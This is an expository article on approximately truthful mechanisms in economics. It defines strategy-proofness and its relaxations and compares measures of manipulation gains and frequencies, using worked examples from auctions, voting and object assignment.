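# Approximate truthfulness in mechanism design: definitions, tests on sampled type profiles, and comparison with strategy-proof mechanisms

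## Mechanisms, private types and truthful reporting

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for people who each know something the rule-maker does not. An auctioneer does not know what the bidders would pay, and a school district does not know which schools families like best. Both have to ask, and the people they ask may do better by lying. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by lying, whatever the others report.

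Many useful mechanisms are not exactly truthful, but participants can gain from lying only a little or only in rare circumstances. Researchers call these mechanisms approximately truthful or near-truthful, and have proposed many ways to measure how far they fall short. This section defines exact truthfulness first because every approximate version loosens some part of it.

### An auction for one item

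Suppose a seller offers one painting to n bidders. Bidder i privately knows vᵢ, the most she would pay for it. This number is her *type*, and the list v = (v₁, …, vₙ) is the *type profile*. Each bidder submits a sealed report. The *mechanism* is the rule that turns the reports into an outcome (here, who gets the painting) and a payment from each bidder. A *misreport* is any report other than the bidder's true type. *Utility* is value minus payment, so bidder i gets vᵢ minus her payment if she wins, and zero if she loses and pays nothing.

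Types can be much more complex than a single number. In an auction of several items, a type contains a value for every bundle of items. In school choice, where no money changes hands, a type is a preference order over schools.

Designers care about properties other than truthfulness. *Efficiency* is the total value the outcome gives participants, often measured as a share of the largest possible total. *Revenue* is the sum of the payments the mechanism collects. *Individual rationality* means that no participant is worse off taking part than staying out. *Budget balance* means that payments in and payments out cancel, so the organiser neither subsidises the mechanism nor keeps a surplus.

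### Strategy-proofness

Write uᵢ(r, b₋ᵢ) for the utility of bidder i, whose true value is vᵢ, when she reports r and the others report b₋ᵢ. The mechanism is *strategy-proof*, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible, if

uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(r, b₋ᵢ)

for every bidder i, every true value vᵢ, every misreport r and every combination b₋ᵢ of reports by the others. The others may be lying. But any report they could make would be the honest report of some type, so a check of every type profile with the others truthful covers all the cases.

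The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, proposed it as an improvement on the usual sealed tender. To see that it is strategy-proof, let m be the highest bid among bidder i's rivals. Her own bid determines whether she wins, but it has no effect on m, which is the price she pays if she does. The proof then splits in two, as Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham do in *Bidding in Second-Price Auctions*, according to whether an honest bid would win:

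- If the honest bid wins, then vᵢ ≥ m, and honesty gives her vᵢ − m, which is at least zero. Any other winning bid gives her the same, and a losing bid gives her zero.
- If the honest bid loses, then vᵢ ≤ m, and honesty gives her zero. Any other losing bid also gives her zero, and a winning bid gives her vᵢ − m, which is at most zero.

No misreport helps in either case. The argument never mentions what the rivals' values are or why they bid as they do.

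A first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, is not strategy-proof, as one example shows. A bidder who values the painting at 100 and faces a top rival bid of 70 gains nothing by bidding honestly, because she wins and pays 100. A bid of 71 leaves her with 29. In practice she does not know the top rival bid, so she has to guess how far below her value to bid. Vickrey worked out the equilibrium for N bidders whose values all follow the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each bids (N − 1)/N of her value, which is half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. The best bid therefore depends on the number of rivals and on what the bidders believe about one another.

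Strategy-proofness guarantees only that a participant acting alone cannot gain by misreporting. Vickrey's argument assumes that bidders do not collude, and he also worried that a seller might submit a fake bid just below the highest one.

### Truth that is best on average

A weaker condition asks for truth to be best only on average. Suppose that type profiles follow a known probability distribution, the *prior*. A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if

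E[uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ)]

for every bidder i, every true value vᵢ and every misreport r, where the average runs over the others' types v₋ᵢ and the others report truthfully.

The averaging allows mechanisms that strategy-proofness rules out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey for that year's economics prize, gives the example of a community deciding whether to build a bridge. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments that make the decision efficient and honesty a dominant strategy, but the payments generally do not add up to the cost of the bridge. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget by requiring only that honesty be each person's best choice on average. Under their mechanism, some people who know their own type would still rather not take part.

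Bayesian incentive compatibility and near-truthfulness relax different requirements. Suppose two bidders have values that are uniform between 0 and 1. In a first-price auction, each would bid half her value. Now suppose the bidders report their values instead, and the highest reporter wins and pays half of what she reported. A bidder with value v who reports r against a truthful rival wins with probability r, so her expected utility is r(v − r/2). This is largest at r = v, so the auction is Bayesian incentive compatible.

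In one type profile, a bidder values the painting at 0.8 and her rival values it at 0.2. If she reports truthfully, she pays 0.4 and her utility is 0.4. If she reported 0.21, she would still win but pay only 0.105, for a utility of 0.695. She therefore loses almost 0.3 by reporting truthfully, more than a third of what the painting is worth to her. The guarantee also fails if the prior is wrong. If her rival's value is actually uniform between 0 and 0.5, she should report 0.5, which raises her expected utility from 0.4 to 0.55.

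Bayesian incentive compatibility requires the average gain from lying to be at most zero under one prior, but the gain at a particular profile can still be large. A near-truthful mechanism lets participants gain from lying but keeps the gain small or rare by some stated measure. Neither property implies the other in general, though they overlap when the chosen measure is itself an average over a prior.

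*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible under every prior must be strategy-proof. This follows because a prior may put all its probability on a single type profile, and the average utility under that prior is the utility at that profile. A designer who wants Bayesian incentive compatibility without committing to a prior therefore needs exact strategy-proofness.

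### The revelation principle

The halving auction is an example of a general construction, which starts from any mechanism and any equilibrium of it in which a participant of type t sends the message m(t). The construction produces a second mechanism that asks only for types and treats a report of t′ exactly as the first treated the message m(t′). Lying in the second mechanism amounts to sending another type's message in the first. No participant gains from this, because m(t) was already the best message for type t. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the second mechanism, and the outcomes are the same. This result is called the *revelation principle*.

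The revelation principle allows a designer who wants to know what any mechanism can achieve in equilibrium to search only the truthful ones, because any goal that some mechanism can reach in equilibrium can also be reached by a truthful one. This argument does not treat truthfulness as valuable in itself. Lubin and Parkes (2012) point out in *Approximate Strategyproofness* that the incentive constraints are there to capture the idea of studying a mechanism in equilibrium.

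The kind of equilibrium also carries over. A mechanism with dominant strategies yields a strategy-proof one, but a mechanism with a Bayesian equilibrium yields only Bayesian incentive compatibility. This is why the halving auction is Bayesian incentive compatible but not strategy-proof.

The principle concerns one equilibrium at a time, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants may settle on a different and worse one. The construction also needs the function m, which in a Bayesian equilibrium depends on the prior, so a designer who does not know the prior cannot build the second mechanism. Hartline shows how much can be lost as a result, using trade between one buyer and one seller. If a coin toss picks one of them to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, they realise at least half of the gains from trade that the best mechanism tailored to the prior would deliver. But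 no mechanism that has traders report their types, makes truthful reporting an equilibrium under every prior and runs no deficit can guarantee any positive fraction of those gains.

Lying may also be costly in itself, for example when it requires faking a document. An equilibrium can then separate two types by a message that has a low cost for one and a high cost for the other, and a mechanism that just asks agents for their types may fail to separate them. *Score-based mechanisms* credits Kephart and Conitzer with conditions on reporting costs under which truth-telling is still without loss of generality.

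The revelation principle mostly does not cover near-truthful mechanisms. Their defenders hope that people will report truthfully even though some could gain a little by lying. Truthful reporting is then not an equilibrium, which the principle's construction requires, so there may be no strategy-proof mechanism with the same outcomes. If participants pursue the gains and reach an equilibrium, the principle applies to the outcomes of that equilibrium, which may differ from those the designer intended.

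### The case for exact truthfulness

Much of the appeal of strategy-proofness is that it saves people work. A bidder in a first-price auction has to research the whole market, which Vickrey counted among the format's disadvantages. In a second-price auction, she only has to decide what the item is worth to her. Lubin and Parkes add that she has no reason to revise her report when others change theirs, which matters if the mechanism runs over time.

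The organiser can also honestly advise everyone to report the truth. Azevedo and Budish (2016), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, describe this as a measure of fairness, since participants who lack the information or sophistication to game the system are at no disadvantage to those who have both. Officials who chose a new way of assigning pupils to high schools cited this advantage.

Predictions about a strategy-proof mechanism are also robust because they do not depend on assumptions about what participants believe. Bayesian incentive compatibility lacks this robustness and most of the other benefits of strategy-proofness, and Lubin and Parkes do not regard it as an adequate substitute. They call mechanisms that are only Bayesian incentive compatible "fragile" because they depend on the designer having accurate beliefs about participants' preferences.

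Finally, truthful reports are useful data for planning. A school district, for example, can learn from them which schools families want. Exact strategy-proofness removes the reason to lie, but it does not guarantee truthful reports, because some participants do not recognise that truth is in their interest. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* presents field evidence of applicants misrepresenting their preferences in a high-stakes match that used a strategy-proof procedure.

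### The case for relaxing it

Strategy-proofness is an all-or-nothing condition. Azevedo and Budish note that a mechanism fails it if one participant can gain a tiny amount by misreporting in one configuration of preferences. That participant may have no way of knowing that the configuration has arisen, or may find that working out the right lie takes more effort than the gain is worth.

Lubin and Parkes give three theoretical reasons for wanting something weaker than strategy-proofness. The most familiar is that strategy-proofness conflicts with other goals, as impossibility theorems show for matching, voting, trade and auctions of bundles. One recent example is budget division, where voters approve or disapprove of projects and a rule splits the money among the projects. No strategy-proof rule is both efficient and guaranteed to fund at least one project that each voter approves of, though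 this may be a different project for each voter. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, studied the rule that maximises the product of the voters' utilities. It is efficient and satisfies demanding fairness conditions, and they proved that no voter can more than double her utility by misreporting. They suggest that this limit may be enough to deter manipulation, given the effort of learning how others will vote, although doubling one's utility would be a large gain.

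The second reason is that optimal strategy-proof mechanisms are hard to find. The mathematics is manageable when a single number describes a participant's preferences, but much harder with several items. In 2012, Lubin and Parkes listed the revenue-maximising strategy-proof auction of bundles as an open problem even for two items. A weaker condition might make the design problem tractable.

The third is computational. Some problems have fast algorithms that come within a constant factor of the best outcome when everyone is honest, but no fast strategy-proof algorithm that does so. One example is the combinatorial public projects problem, in which a community chooses a limited number of projects to fund and the value a person places on one project can depend on which others are funded.

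Organisers of real markets have often used mechanisms that are not exactly strategy-proof. The US Treasury sells its securities by uniform-price auction, in which all successful bidders pay the same price (TreasuryDirect, *Additional Auction Related FAQs*). A large bidder may be able to keep that price down by asking for less than she wants. Some school districts use a strategy-proof matching algorithm but limit how many schools a family may list, so a family that lists only its true favourites risks getting none of them.

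Search engines adopted the generalised second-price auction to sell the advertising positions beside their results. Each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser one position below. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) showed in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* that truth-telling is not an equilibrium of this auction, although it resembles Vickrey's. Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the next one 90, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $9 and $1. If all three bid their true values, the advertiser with the $10 value pays $9 a click and makes a profit of $100. If she bids $8 instead, she drops to second place, pays $1 a click and makes a profit of $810.

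The gains in that example are too large for the mechanism to count as near-truthful. Course allocation at the Wharton business school is a more favourable case. In 2013 the school replaced its old mechanism with one that is also not strategy-proof, but under which a student in a large class has very little to gain by misreporting. According to Azevedo and Budish, administrators had worried about how easy the old mechanism was to manipulate, but were not concerned that the new one fell short of exact strategy-proofness. The training slides urged students to report their true preferences: "You cannot influence the clearing price (you are only one of 1600 students)." This is not literally true, because one student's report could move a price in some type profile. The advice is sound only if the effect is too small, or too hard to foresee, to be worth exploiting.

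## Measuring the size of the gain from a misreport

Judging whether a gain like the Wharton student's is too small to exploit requires two decisions. The first is whether to assume that a participant choosing her lie knows exactly what the others reported or only how their types are distributed. The second is how to combine the gains at many type profiles into one number. Lubin and Parkes sort the measures in the literature by these two decisions, and the same auction can score 1 on one measure and 1/6 on another.

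### When the participant knows the others' reports

Most of the measures start from *ex post regret*, the most a participant could gain by misreporting if she knew everyone else's report. At type profile v it is

regretᵢ(v) = supᵣ [uᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)],

where sup (the supremum) is the smallest number that no gain exceeds, whichever report r she tries. Regret is never negative, because she could always report the truth.

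In a first-price auction, two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. One has value v, and her rival truthfully bids his value w. Bidding v always gives her a payoff of zero. If v is above w, she could instead bid slightly more than w and keep almost v − w. If v is below w, any winning bid would cost her more than v, so no misreport helps. Her regret is therefore v − w when she has the higher value, and zero otherwise.

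The simplest summary is the worst case over all profiles. Here that is v = 1 and w = 0, with a regret of 1. A mechanism is *ε-strategy-proof* if its worst-case regret is at most ε, or in other words if

uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(r, b₋ᵢ) − ε

for every bidder, true value, misreport and combination of reports by the others. The idea, which Schummer (1999) made the premise of an early version, is that people with little to gain from manipulating will not bother. The first-price auction satisfies the condition only for ε = 1, which is no constraint at all, since nobody can gain more than 1 when no value exceeds 1.

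A designer who has a prior can average instead. For a bidder with value v, the average regret over the rival's values is

∫₀ᵛ (v − w) dw = v²/2.

The average ex post regret of a bidder with value v, v²/2, is largest for v = 1, where it equals 1/2. Lubin and Parkes's prior-based measure is this maximum over types. Averaging over the bidder's own value as well gives ∫₀¹ v²/2 dv = 1/6. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik note in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019) that research on auctions designed by neural networks has used this second kind of average.

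A percentile gives information about the spread of regret that an average does not. In the example, regret exceeds x when v − w > x. The pairs (v, w) that satisfy this form a triangle in the unit square with two sides of length 1 − x, so the probability is (1 − x)²/2. Setting this to 0.05 gives x = 1 − √0.1, so the bidder's regret is below about 0.68 in 95% of profiles.

Lubin and Parkes treat percentiles as a rough way to account for participants not knowing one another's reports. They suggest that a design with negligible regret at the 75th percentile might be good enough in practice, though they know of no theory that connects percentiles to what an imperfectly informed participant could gain. A low percentile can also understate the gains from misreporting. In the first-price auction, the median regret is zero because the bidder has the lower value half the time, but regret at the 75th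 percentile is 0.29.

### When she knows only the distribution

A bidder in a sealed auction usually has to choose her bid without seeing her rival's. The *interim gain* is the most that a participant of a given type can gain on average from one misreport, chosen before she learns anything about the others beyond their distribution:

supᵣ E[uᵢ(r, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)].

In the example, a bid of r wins with probability r and gives the bidder v − r if it wins, so its expected utility is r(v − r). The best bid is v/2, which gains v²/4 over bidding v. The largest interim gain of any type is therefore 1/4, for a bidder who values the painting at 1 and bids 1/2.

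The interim gain differs from average ex post regret only in that we average the gain from each lie before choosing the best one, instead of choosing the best lie at each profile and then averaging. The bidder with value 1 could gain 1/2 on average if she saw each rival bid before choosing her own, and 1/4 if she did not, so seeing the rival's bid raises her average gain by 1/4.

An *ex ante* measure also averages over the participant's own type. If she can choose a different lie for each value, her average gain is ∫₀¹ v²/4 dv = 1/12. If she must commit to one bid before learning her value, her best bid is 1/4, which gains her 1/16 on average.

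Lubin and Parkes suggest comparing any of these figures with the cost of manipulation, in which they include the moral cost of lying. Suppose this cost is 0.01 in the example. A bidder who knows only the distribution gains v²/4 by shading her bid, so shading is worthwhile if her value is above 0.2, as it is for four fifths of bidders.

### When the distribution itself is unknown

Computing an average gain requires a prior, which the designer may not have. Lubin and Parkes call worst-case measures type I and prior-based measures type III. For the intermediate type II measures, the designer assumes that the other participants' types are drawn independently from a single distribution, and considers the worst such distribution.

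A plurality vote shows how much the independence assumption can matter. Suppose a voter gets utility 1 if C wins, almost 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. There are 100 other voters, and ties between A and B go to B. If the others split evenly between A and B, an honest vote for C lets B win, while a vote for A elects A. The voter's worst-case regret is therefore almost 1. But switching to A helps only if the others are exactly tied. If they choose between A and B independently, the probability of a tie is highest when each is equally likely to choose either, and even then it is only about 8%. With 10,000 other voters, it falls to 0.8%.

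Carroll (2012), in *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, applied this kind of measure to voting rules under the name *susceptibility*. By this measure, several voting systems that earlier work had identified as resistant to manipulation were more susceptible than plurality. Azevedo and Budish's strategy-proofness in the large is also defined by the size of the gain, which must vanish as the number of participants grows.

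The independence assumption does not reduce the largest possible gain from a misreport in the first-price auction. With any number of rivals, a distribution can put nearly all of their values close to zero. A bidder with value 1 then gains almost 1 by bidding very low, even if she knows only the distribution.

### How the measures compare

Some of the measures always come in the same order. For any prior and any type,

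interim gain ≤ average ex post regret ≤ worst-case ex post regret.

The left-hand inequality holds because a participant who sees the others' reports can choose a different lie for each set of reports, and she can also use the same lie every time. The right-hand inequality holds because no average exceeds the maximum. In the example, the largest values for any type are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The worst-distribution measures are also at least as large as the prior-based ones if the prior treats the others' types as independent draws from one distribution.

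The highest interim gain of any type can be larger or smaller than ex post regret averaged over all types. The halving auction from earlier, in which the highest reporter wins and pays half of her report, shows why. Its bidders report truthfully, and their values are again uniform. A bidder whose value v exceeds her rival's value w could cut her payment from v/2 to almost w/2, for a gain of (v − w)/2. A bidder who loses with v between w/2 and w could outbid her rival and pay about w/2, for a gain of v − w/2. The same calculations give the right-hand column below.

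| Measure | First-price auction | Halving auction |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case ex post regret | 1 | 1/2 |
| Highest average ex post regret of any type | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Highest interim gain of any type | 1/4 | 0 |
| Average ex post regret | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| 95th percentile of ex post regret | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The halving auction scores better on every row, but its regret is higher at some profiles. For example, a bidder who values the painting at 0.5 and faces a rival who values it at 0.6 has no regret in the first-price auction and a regret of 0.2 in the halving auction. Lubin and Parkes describe a stricter comparison, in which one mechanism dominates another only if its regret is no greater at any profile and smaller at some. Neither auction dominates the other by that standard.

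A zero can mean different things for different measures in the table. Worst-case regret is zero exactly when the mechanism is strategy-proof. Zero average ex post regret means almost the same. Regret is never negative, so its average can be zero only if regret is zero at every profile, except perhaps on a set of profiles with total probability zero. Zero interim gain shows only that the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible.

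What if the interim gain is zero under every independent distribution? With one rival this does imply exact strategy-proofness, because a distribution can put nearly all its weight on any single report. With several rivals it does not. Suppose a lie gains a participant 1 when her two rivals have different types and costs her 1 when their types match. If each rival independently has one type with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, the average gain is

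2p(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² = −(2p − 1)²,

which is never positive. Hartline's result escapes this problem because it covers every prior, including those under which the rivals' types always differ.

Lubin and Parkes do not think any one of these measures is right for every purpose. Ex post regret assumes an implausibly well-informed participant, but it is simpler to work with and bounds the interim gain from above. It can also matter in itself, because people who later learn that they could have gained by lying may feel that the mechanism was unfair. Interim gains are based on a more realistic view of what people know but are probably harder to compute.

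### Small lies and payment comparisons

Some participants may only make small adjustments to the truth, for example in a repeated auction where they see the results. The *marginal incentive* is the rate at which utility rises as a report moves slightly away from the true type. In the first-price auction it is 1 for the winner, who saves a cent for every cent she takes off her bid. It is 1/2 in the halving auction.

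The marginal incentive to misreport is usually zero in the generalised second-price auction. The advertiser in the earlier example would have gained nothing by bidding $9.99 instead of $10, although a bid of $8 gained her $710. So a zero marginal incentive at most profiles doesn't rule out gains from larger lies. Near a tie, small lies can also be profitable. If she valued a click at $9.01, lowering her bid by two cents would drop her to second place and raise her profit from $1 to about $721. This is consistent with Carroll's result that in many common settings, a mechanism with no profitable small misreport anywhere has no profitable misreport at all. Lubin and Parkes regard marginal incentives as secondary, though probably important in practice.

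Another approach avoids searching for lies altogether. It compares the payments a mechanism collects with those of a strategy-proof *reference* mechanism that chooses the same winners. Lubin and Parkes measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

∫ h_ref(p) ln[h_ref(p)/h(p)] dp,

where h is the probability density of payments in the mechanism and h_ref the density in the reference. For the first-price auction the natural reference is the second-price auction. With truthful bids, the winner pays the higher value in one and the lower value in the other, with densities 2p and 2(1 − p), and the divergence comes to exactly 1.

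The divergence is useful because it can be computed without finding the best misreport, but it can be misleading. The halving auction never charges more than 1/2 and the second-price auction sometimes does, so the divergence between them is infinite, even though no bidder in the halving auction can gain on average by lying.

### Gains as a ratio

Unlike the measures so far, which subtract one utility from another, the *incentive ratio* is the utility from lying divided by the utility from telling the truth, maximized over all profiles, participants and misreports. Aziz and colleagues set 0/0 to 1 and x/0 to infinity for positive x. With these conventions, a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when its incentive ratio is 1.

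In their budget-division example, a voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to projects she approves of, and the egalitarian rule first makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible. Of seven voters, two approve only project a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. The voter who approves b and c gets 1/2 if she is honest. If she hides her approval of c, she appears to want only b, so the rule must fund b as well, and it still funds c because of the last voter. Each project then gets a third of the budget and her utility rises to 2/3, a ratio of 4/3.

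This rule's worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the number of projects. The maximum payment rule's worst-case ratio grows with the number of voters. That rule assigns each of n voters 1/n of the budget and spends it on something the voter approves of, so an honest voter gets at least 1/n. No one can get more than 1, so the ratio cannot exceed n, and Aziz and colleagues show that it does grow in proportion to n.

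Ratios of this kind come from the study of Fisher markets, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods. If buyers spend fixed shares of their budgets on each good (Cobb–Douglas preferences), the ratio is e^(1/e), or about 1.44. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) finds that the ratio can be infinite when traders bring goods to the market instead of money, because one trader's lie can wipe out the market value of another trader's goods. The ratio is again e^(1/e) when there are two traders and two goods, and each trader brings some of both goods.

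A ratio doesn't change if all utilities are multiplied by ten, but it does depend on where zero is set. An honest bidder in the first-price auction gets zero, so any gain makes the ratio infinite. If she also received 10 units of utility from taking part, the worst-case gain of 1 would give a ratio of only 1.1.

### What counts as small

A claim that nobody can gain more than 0.05 by misreporting is meaningless without a unit. In an auction the unit is money, and the figures in the table assume that the highest possible value is 1. If values ran up to $1,000, every figure would be a thousand times larger.

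Comparing regret with the highest possible value can make the regret seem smaller than it is. In a second-price auction, an honest bidder earns v − w when she has the higher value and nothing otherwise, which is exactly her regret in the first-price auction. Her average regret of 1/6 in the first-price auction therefore equals everything she would have earned on average in the second-price auction.

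Matching and voting mechanisms often collect only preference orders, which provide no natural unit of utility. If a participant prefers A to B, many utility functions fit, and multiplying one of them by a thousand gives another that fits just as well but makes the gain from any lie a thousand times larger. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, point out that without a limit on utilities, ε-strategy-proofness would be equivalent to exact strategy-proofness, since any positive gain could be scaled up past ε.

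The usual remedy is to keep every utility between 0 and 1, as Birrell and Pass (2011) do in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* and as Carroll does. A gain of 1 then means getting one's first choice instead of one's last, with the strongest preference the scale allows, and ε is a fraction of that maximum. This scaling does not make gains comparable between people, because we have no basis for assuming that one voter's full range matters as much as another's.

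Mennle and Seuken reduce checking the condition for every utility function to a finite test. For each rank k, no misreport may raise the participant's probability of getting one of her top k choices by more than ε. This is enough because any utility function with values between 0 and 1 is a weighted mixture of simple ones that assign 1 to the top k choices and 0 to the rest, plus a constant that doesn't affect gains.

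Even with normalised utilities, the worst-case gain says little about a deterministic voting rule. If a voter can ever change the winner to someone she prefers, that gain is almost 1, because some utility function puts the new winner near 1 and the old one near 0. Birrell and Pass therefore turned to randomised rules, and found that what counts as a small ε depends on the number of voters n. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/n, any deterministic rule has an ε-strategy-proof random approximation. If ε shrinks faster, only trivial rules qualify, meaning lotteries over rules that each depend on one voter or allow at most two winners. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) credits them with this impossibility result only for ε of smaller order than 1/n², and argues that even a gain of 1/n² may be too much in some settings.

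### Partial strategy-proofness

A designer can also ask who gains at all from a misreport, rather than limit how much anyone can gain. Mennle and Seuken (2014) do this in *Partial Strategyproofness* for the assignment of objects, such as school places, without money. Their leading example is the *Probabilistic Serial* mechanism. Everyone "eats" probability shares of their favourite object at the same speed, and moves on to the next available object on their list when one runs out. Each person stops when their shares add up to 1, and these shares are their chances of receiving each object.

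Suppose there are three people and one copy each of a, b and c. Person 1 prefers a to b to c, person 2 prefers b to a to c, and person 3 prefers b to c to a. If all are honest, person 1 eats a alone until b runs out at time 1/2. Person 2 then starts eating a too, and it runs out at time 3/4, so person 1 ends with a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of c. If person 1 claims to like b best, all three share b until time 1/3, and persons 1 and 2 then share a. Person 1's chances become 1/2 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/6 for c.

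Let c have utility 0. The lie lowers the agent's utility by a quarter of u(a) and raises it by a third of u(b), so the agent benefits only if u(b) is more than 3/4 of u(a). Among agents who prefer a to b, only those who are nearly indifferent between the two have a reason to lie.

In general, suppose we subtract the utility of a person's last choice from all of that person's utilities. A mechanism is *r-partially strategy-proof* if reporting truthfully is a dominant strategy for everyone who then values each object at most r times as much as any object they prefer to it. The mechanism's *degree of strategy-proofness* is the largest r for which this holds, and a degree of 1 means exact strategy-proofness. Probabilistic Serial has a degree of 3/4 with three people and three single objects, and 1/2 with four people and four single objects. Its degree approaches 1 as the number of people and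 the number of copies of each object grow.

Mennle and Seuken also identify what a mechanism gives up when its degree falls below 1. Suppose a person swaps two neighbouring objects in her report. Exact strategy-proofness is equivalent to three requirements:

- Her chance of the object she moved up must rise, unless the swap changes nothing at all.
- Her chances of anything she ranks above the pair must stay the same.
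- Her chances of anything she ranks below the pair must stay the same.

A mechanism has a positive degree exactly when it satisfies the requirements about the promoted object and the objects above the pair. The example violates the remaining requirement, about objects below the pair, because swapping a and b reduced person 1's chance of c from 1/4 to 1/6.

The degree can distinguish between mechanisms that look alike. Under the classical Boston mechanism for school places, a rejected student applies to the next school on her list even if that school is already full, which wastes a round. Under an adaptive version, she applies instead to the highest-ranked school on her list that still has places. With random priorities, at least four students and four schools, and exactly as many places as students, the adaptive version has a positive degree, while the classical version has a degree of zero.

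A high degree also limits how much the remaining people can gain. With m objects and utilities between 0 and 1, r-partial strategy-proofness implies ε-strategy-proofness, where ε is the sum of 1 − rᵏ for k from 1 to m. For three objects, ε is about 0.06 when r is 0.99. When r is 3/4, ε is above 1, which is no limit because no one can gain more than 1 anyway, although person 1's lie in the example could never gain more than 1/12.

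The converse is false. Mennle and Seuken describe a mechanism for n people that gives a person a fixed object with probability (n − 1)/n and the object she ranks last with probability 1/n. Nobody can gain more than 1/n by lying, so with a thousand people the mechanism is 0.001-strategy-proof. But its degree is zero, because everyone does better by ranking their favourite object last, however strong or weak their preferences are.

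## Measuring how often a misreport pays

In Mennle and Seuken's thousand-person mechanism, everyone can gain by lying at every type profile, but only by a tiny amount. The size of the gains alone therefore does not show how common they are.

A type profile is *manipulable* if at least one participant could gain by misreporting while the others tell the truth. The *Nitzan–Kelly index* is the share of profiles that are manipulable. It is named after Nitzan, who wrote *The vulnerability of point-voting schemes to preference variation and strategic manipulation* (1985), and Jerry Kelly, who counted manipulable profiles for many voting rules.

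The *survival rate* is the share of profiles at which a deviation test finds no profitable misreport. If the test tries every misreport, the survival rate is one minus the Nitzan–Kelly index. If it tries only some, it may miss profitable misreports and so overstate the survival rate. Lubin and Parkes note that truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium at any profile where no profitable misreport exists, so an agent who knew all the others' types would not want to change her own report.

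### Plurality with three voters

Suppose three voters each rank candidates a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Each voter has six possible orders, so there are 6³ = 216 profiles.

If two or three voters share a favourite, that candidate wins. Voters who rank the winner first have no reason to misreport, and a single voter with a different favourite cannot change the result. A misreport can therefore benefit a voter only if the three voters have three different favourites, which happens in 48 profiles, all won by candidate a on the tie-break.

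The voter who likes b best can elect c by voting for it, and gains if she prefers c to a. Likewise, the voter who likes c best can elect b by voting for it, and gains if she prefers b to a. Each of these preferences holds in half of the 48 profiles. Neither holds in 12 of them, so at least one voter can gain in the other 36. The Nitzan–Kelly index is therefore 36/216, or 1/6, and the survival rate is 5/6.

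### Four rates that are easy to confuse

The same example gives a much lower rate if we count voters or lies instead of profiles. Two voters could gain by lying at 12 of the 36 manipulable profiles, and only one could at the other 24. Counting each voter at each profile separately, a voter could gain by lying in 48 of 216 × 3 = 648 cases. In each of these 48 cases, two of the six possible orders would benefit the voter, because only the first place matters. A random order submitted by a random voter at a random profile therefore benefits that voter in 96 of 3,888 cases.

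| What we count | Cases in which a lie pays | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 36 of 216 | 16.7% |
| Voters at each profile | 48 of 648 | 7.4% |
| Orders each voter could submit at each profile | 96 of 3,888 | 2.5% |

In a large market, the rate per profile and the rate per participant can differ greatly. Suppose each of 14,000 applicants independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain. At least one of them could gain at about 75% of profiles, so the survival rate would be only about 25%, even though almost every applicant could safely tell the truth.

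The rate per misreport can make a mechanism look safer than it is. If a tester tried one random order for each voter in the example at each profile, the test would on average find a profitable misreport at about 7% of profiles instead of 17%.

A randomised rule adds a fourth rate, the share of its random draws in which an agent gains by lying. Suppose the voting rule now breaks three-way ties at random. One voter has the order a, b, c, and of the other two, one likes b best and the other likes c best. If the draw selects a or b, she cannot improve on the result. If it selects c, she gains by voting for b, so she has a profitable lie in one draw out of three. Lubin and Parkes define a measure of this kind as the highest probability, at any profile, that a lie is profitable. They report that Archer and co-authors obtained useful results from mechanisms in which the designer can trade this probability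 against other goals.

A lie that helps in few draws can still be the better choice before the draw. If this voter tells the truth, each candidate wins with probability 1/3. If she votes for b, then b wins for certain. With utilities of 1 for a, u for b and 0 for c, her expected utility is (1 + u)/3 if she is honest and u if she lies. The lie is therefore better whenever u is above 1/2, although it helps her in only a third of draws and hurts her in another third.

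### Comparing voting rules

With three candidates, the Borda rule gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second place. Kelly (1993), in *Almost all social choice rules are highly manipulable, but a few aren't*, found that with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking, Borda is manipulable at 51 of the 216 profiles, compared with 36 for plurality.

Kelly also built 50,000 rules by choosing the winner at each profile at random. On average they were manipulable at 204 profiles, and the least manipulable at 184. Borda looks excellent by comparison, though most of the random rules would make no sense as voting rules. With two voters, the average random rule was manipulable at 30.9 of 36 profiles and Borda at 14. The average fell to 16.5 among rules that never elect a candidate when both voters prefer the same other candidate. In a smaller sample of rules under which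 a candidate cannot lose by moving up in voters' rankings, the average was 13.4, slightly below Borda's 14.

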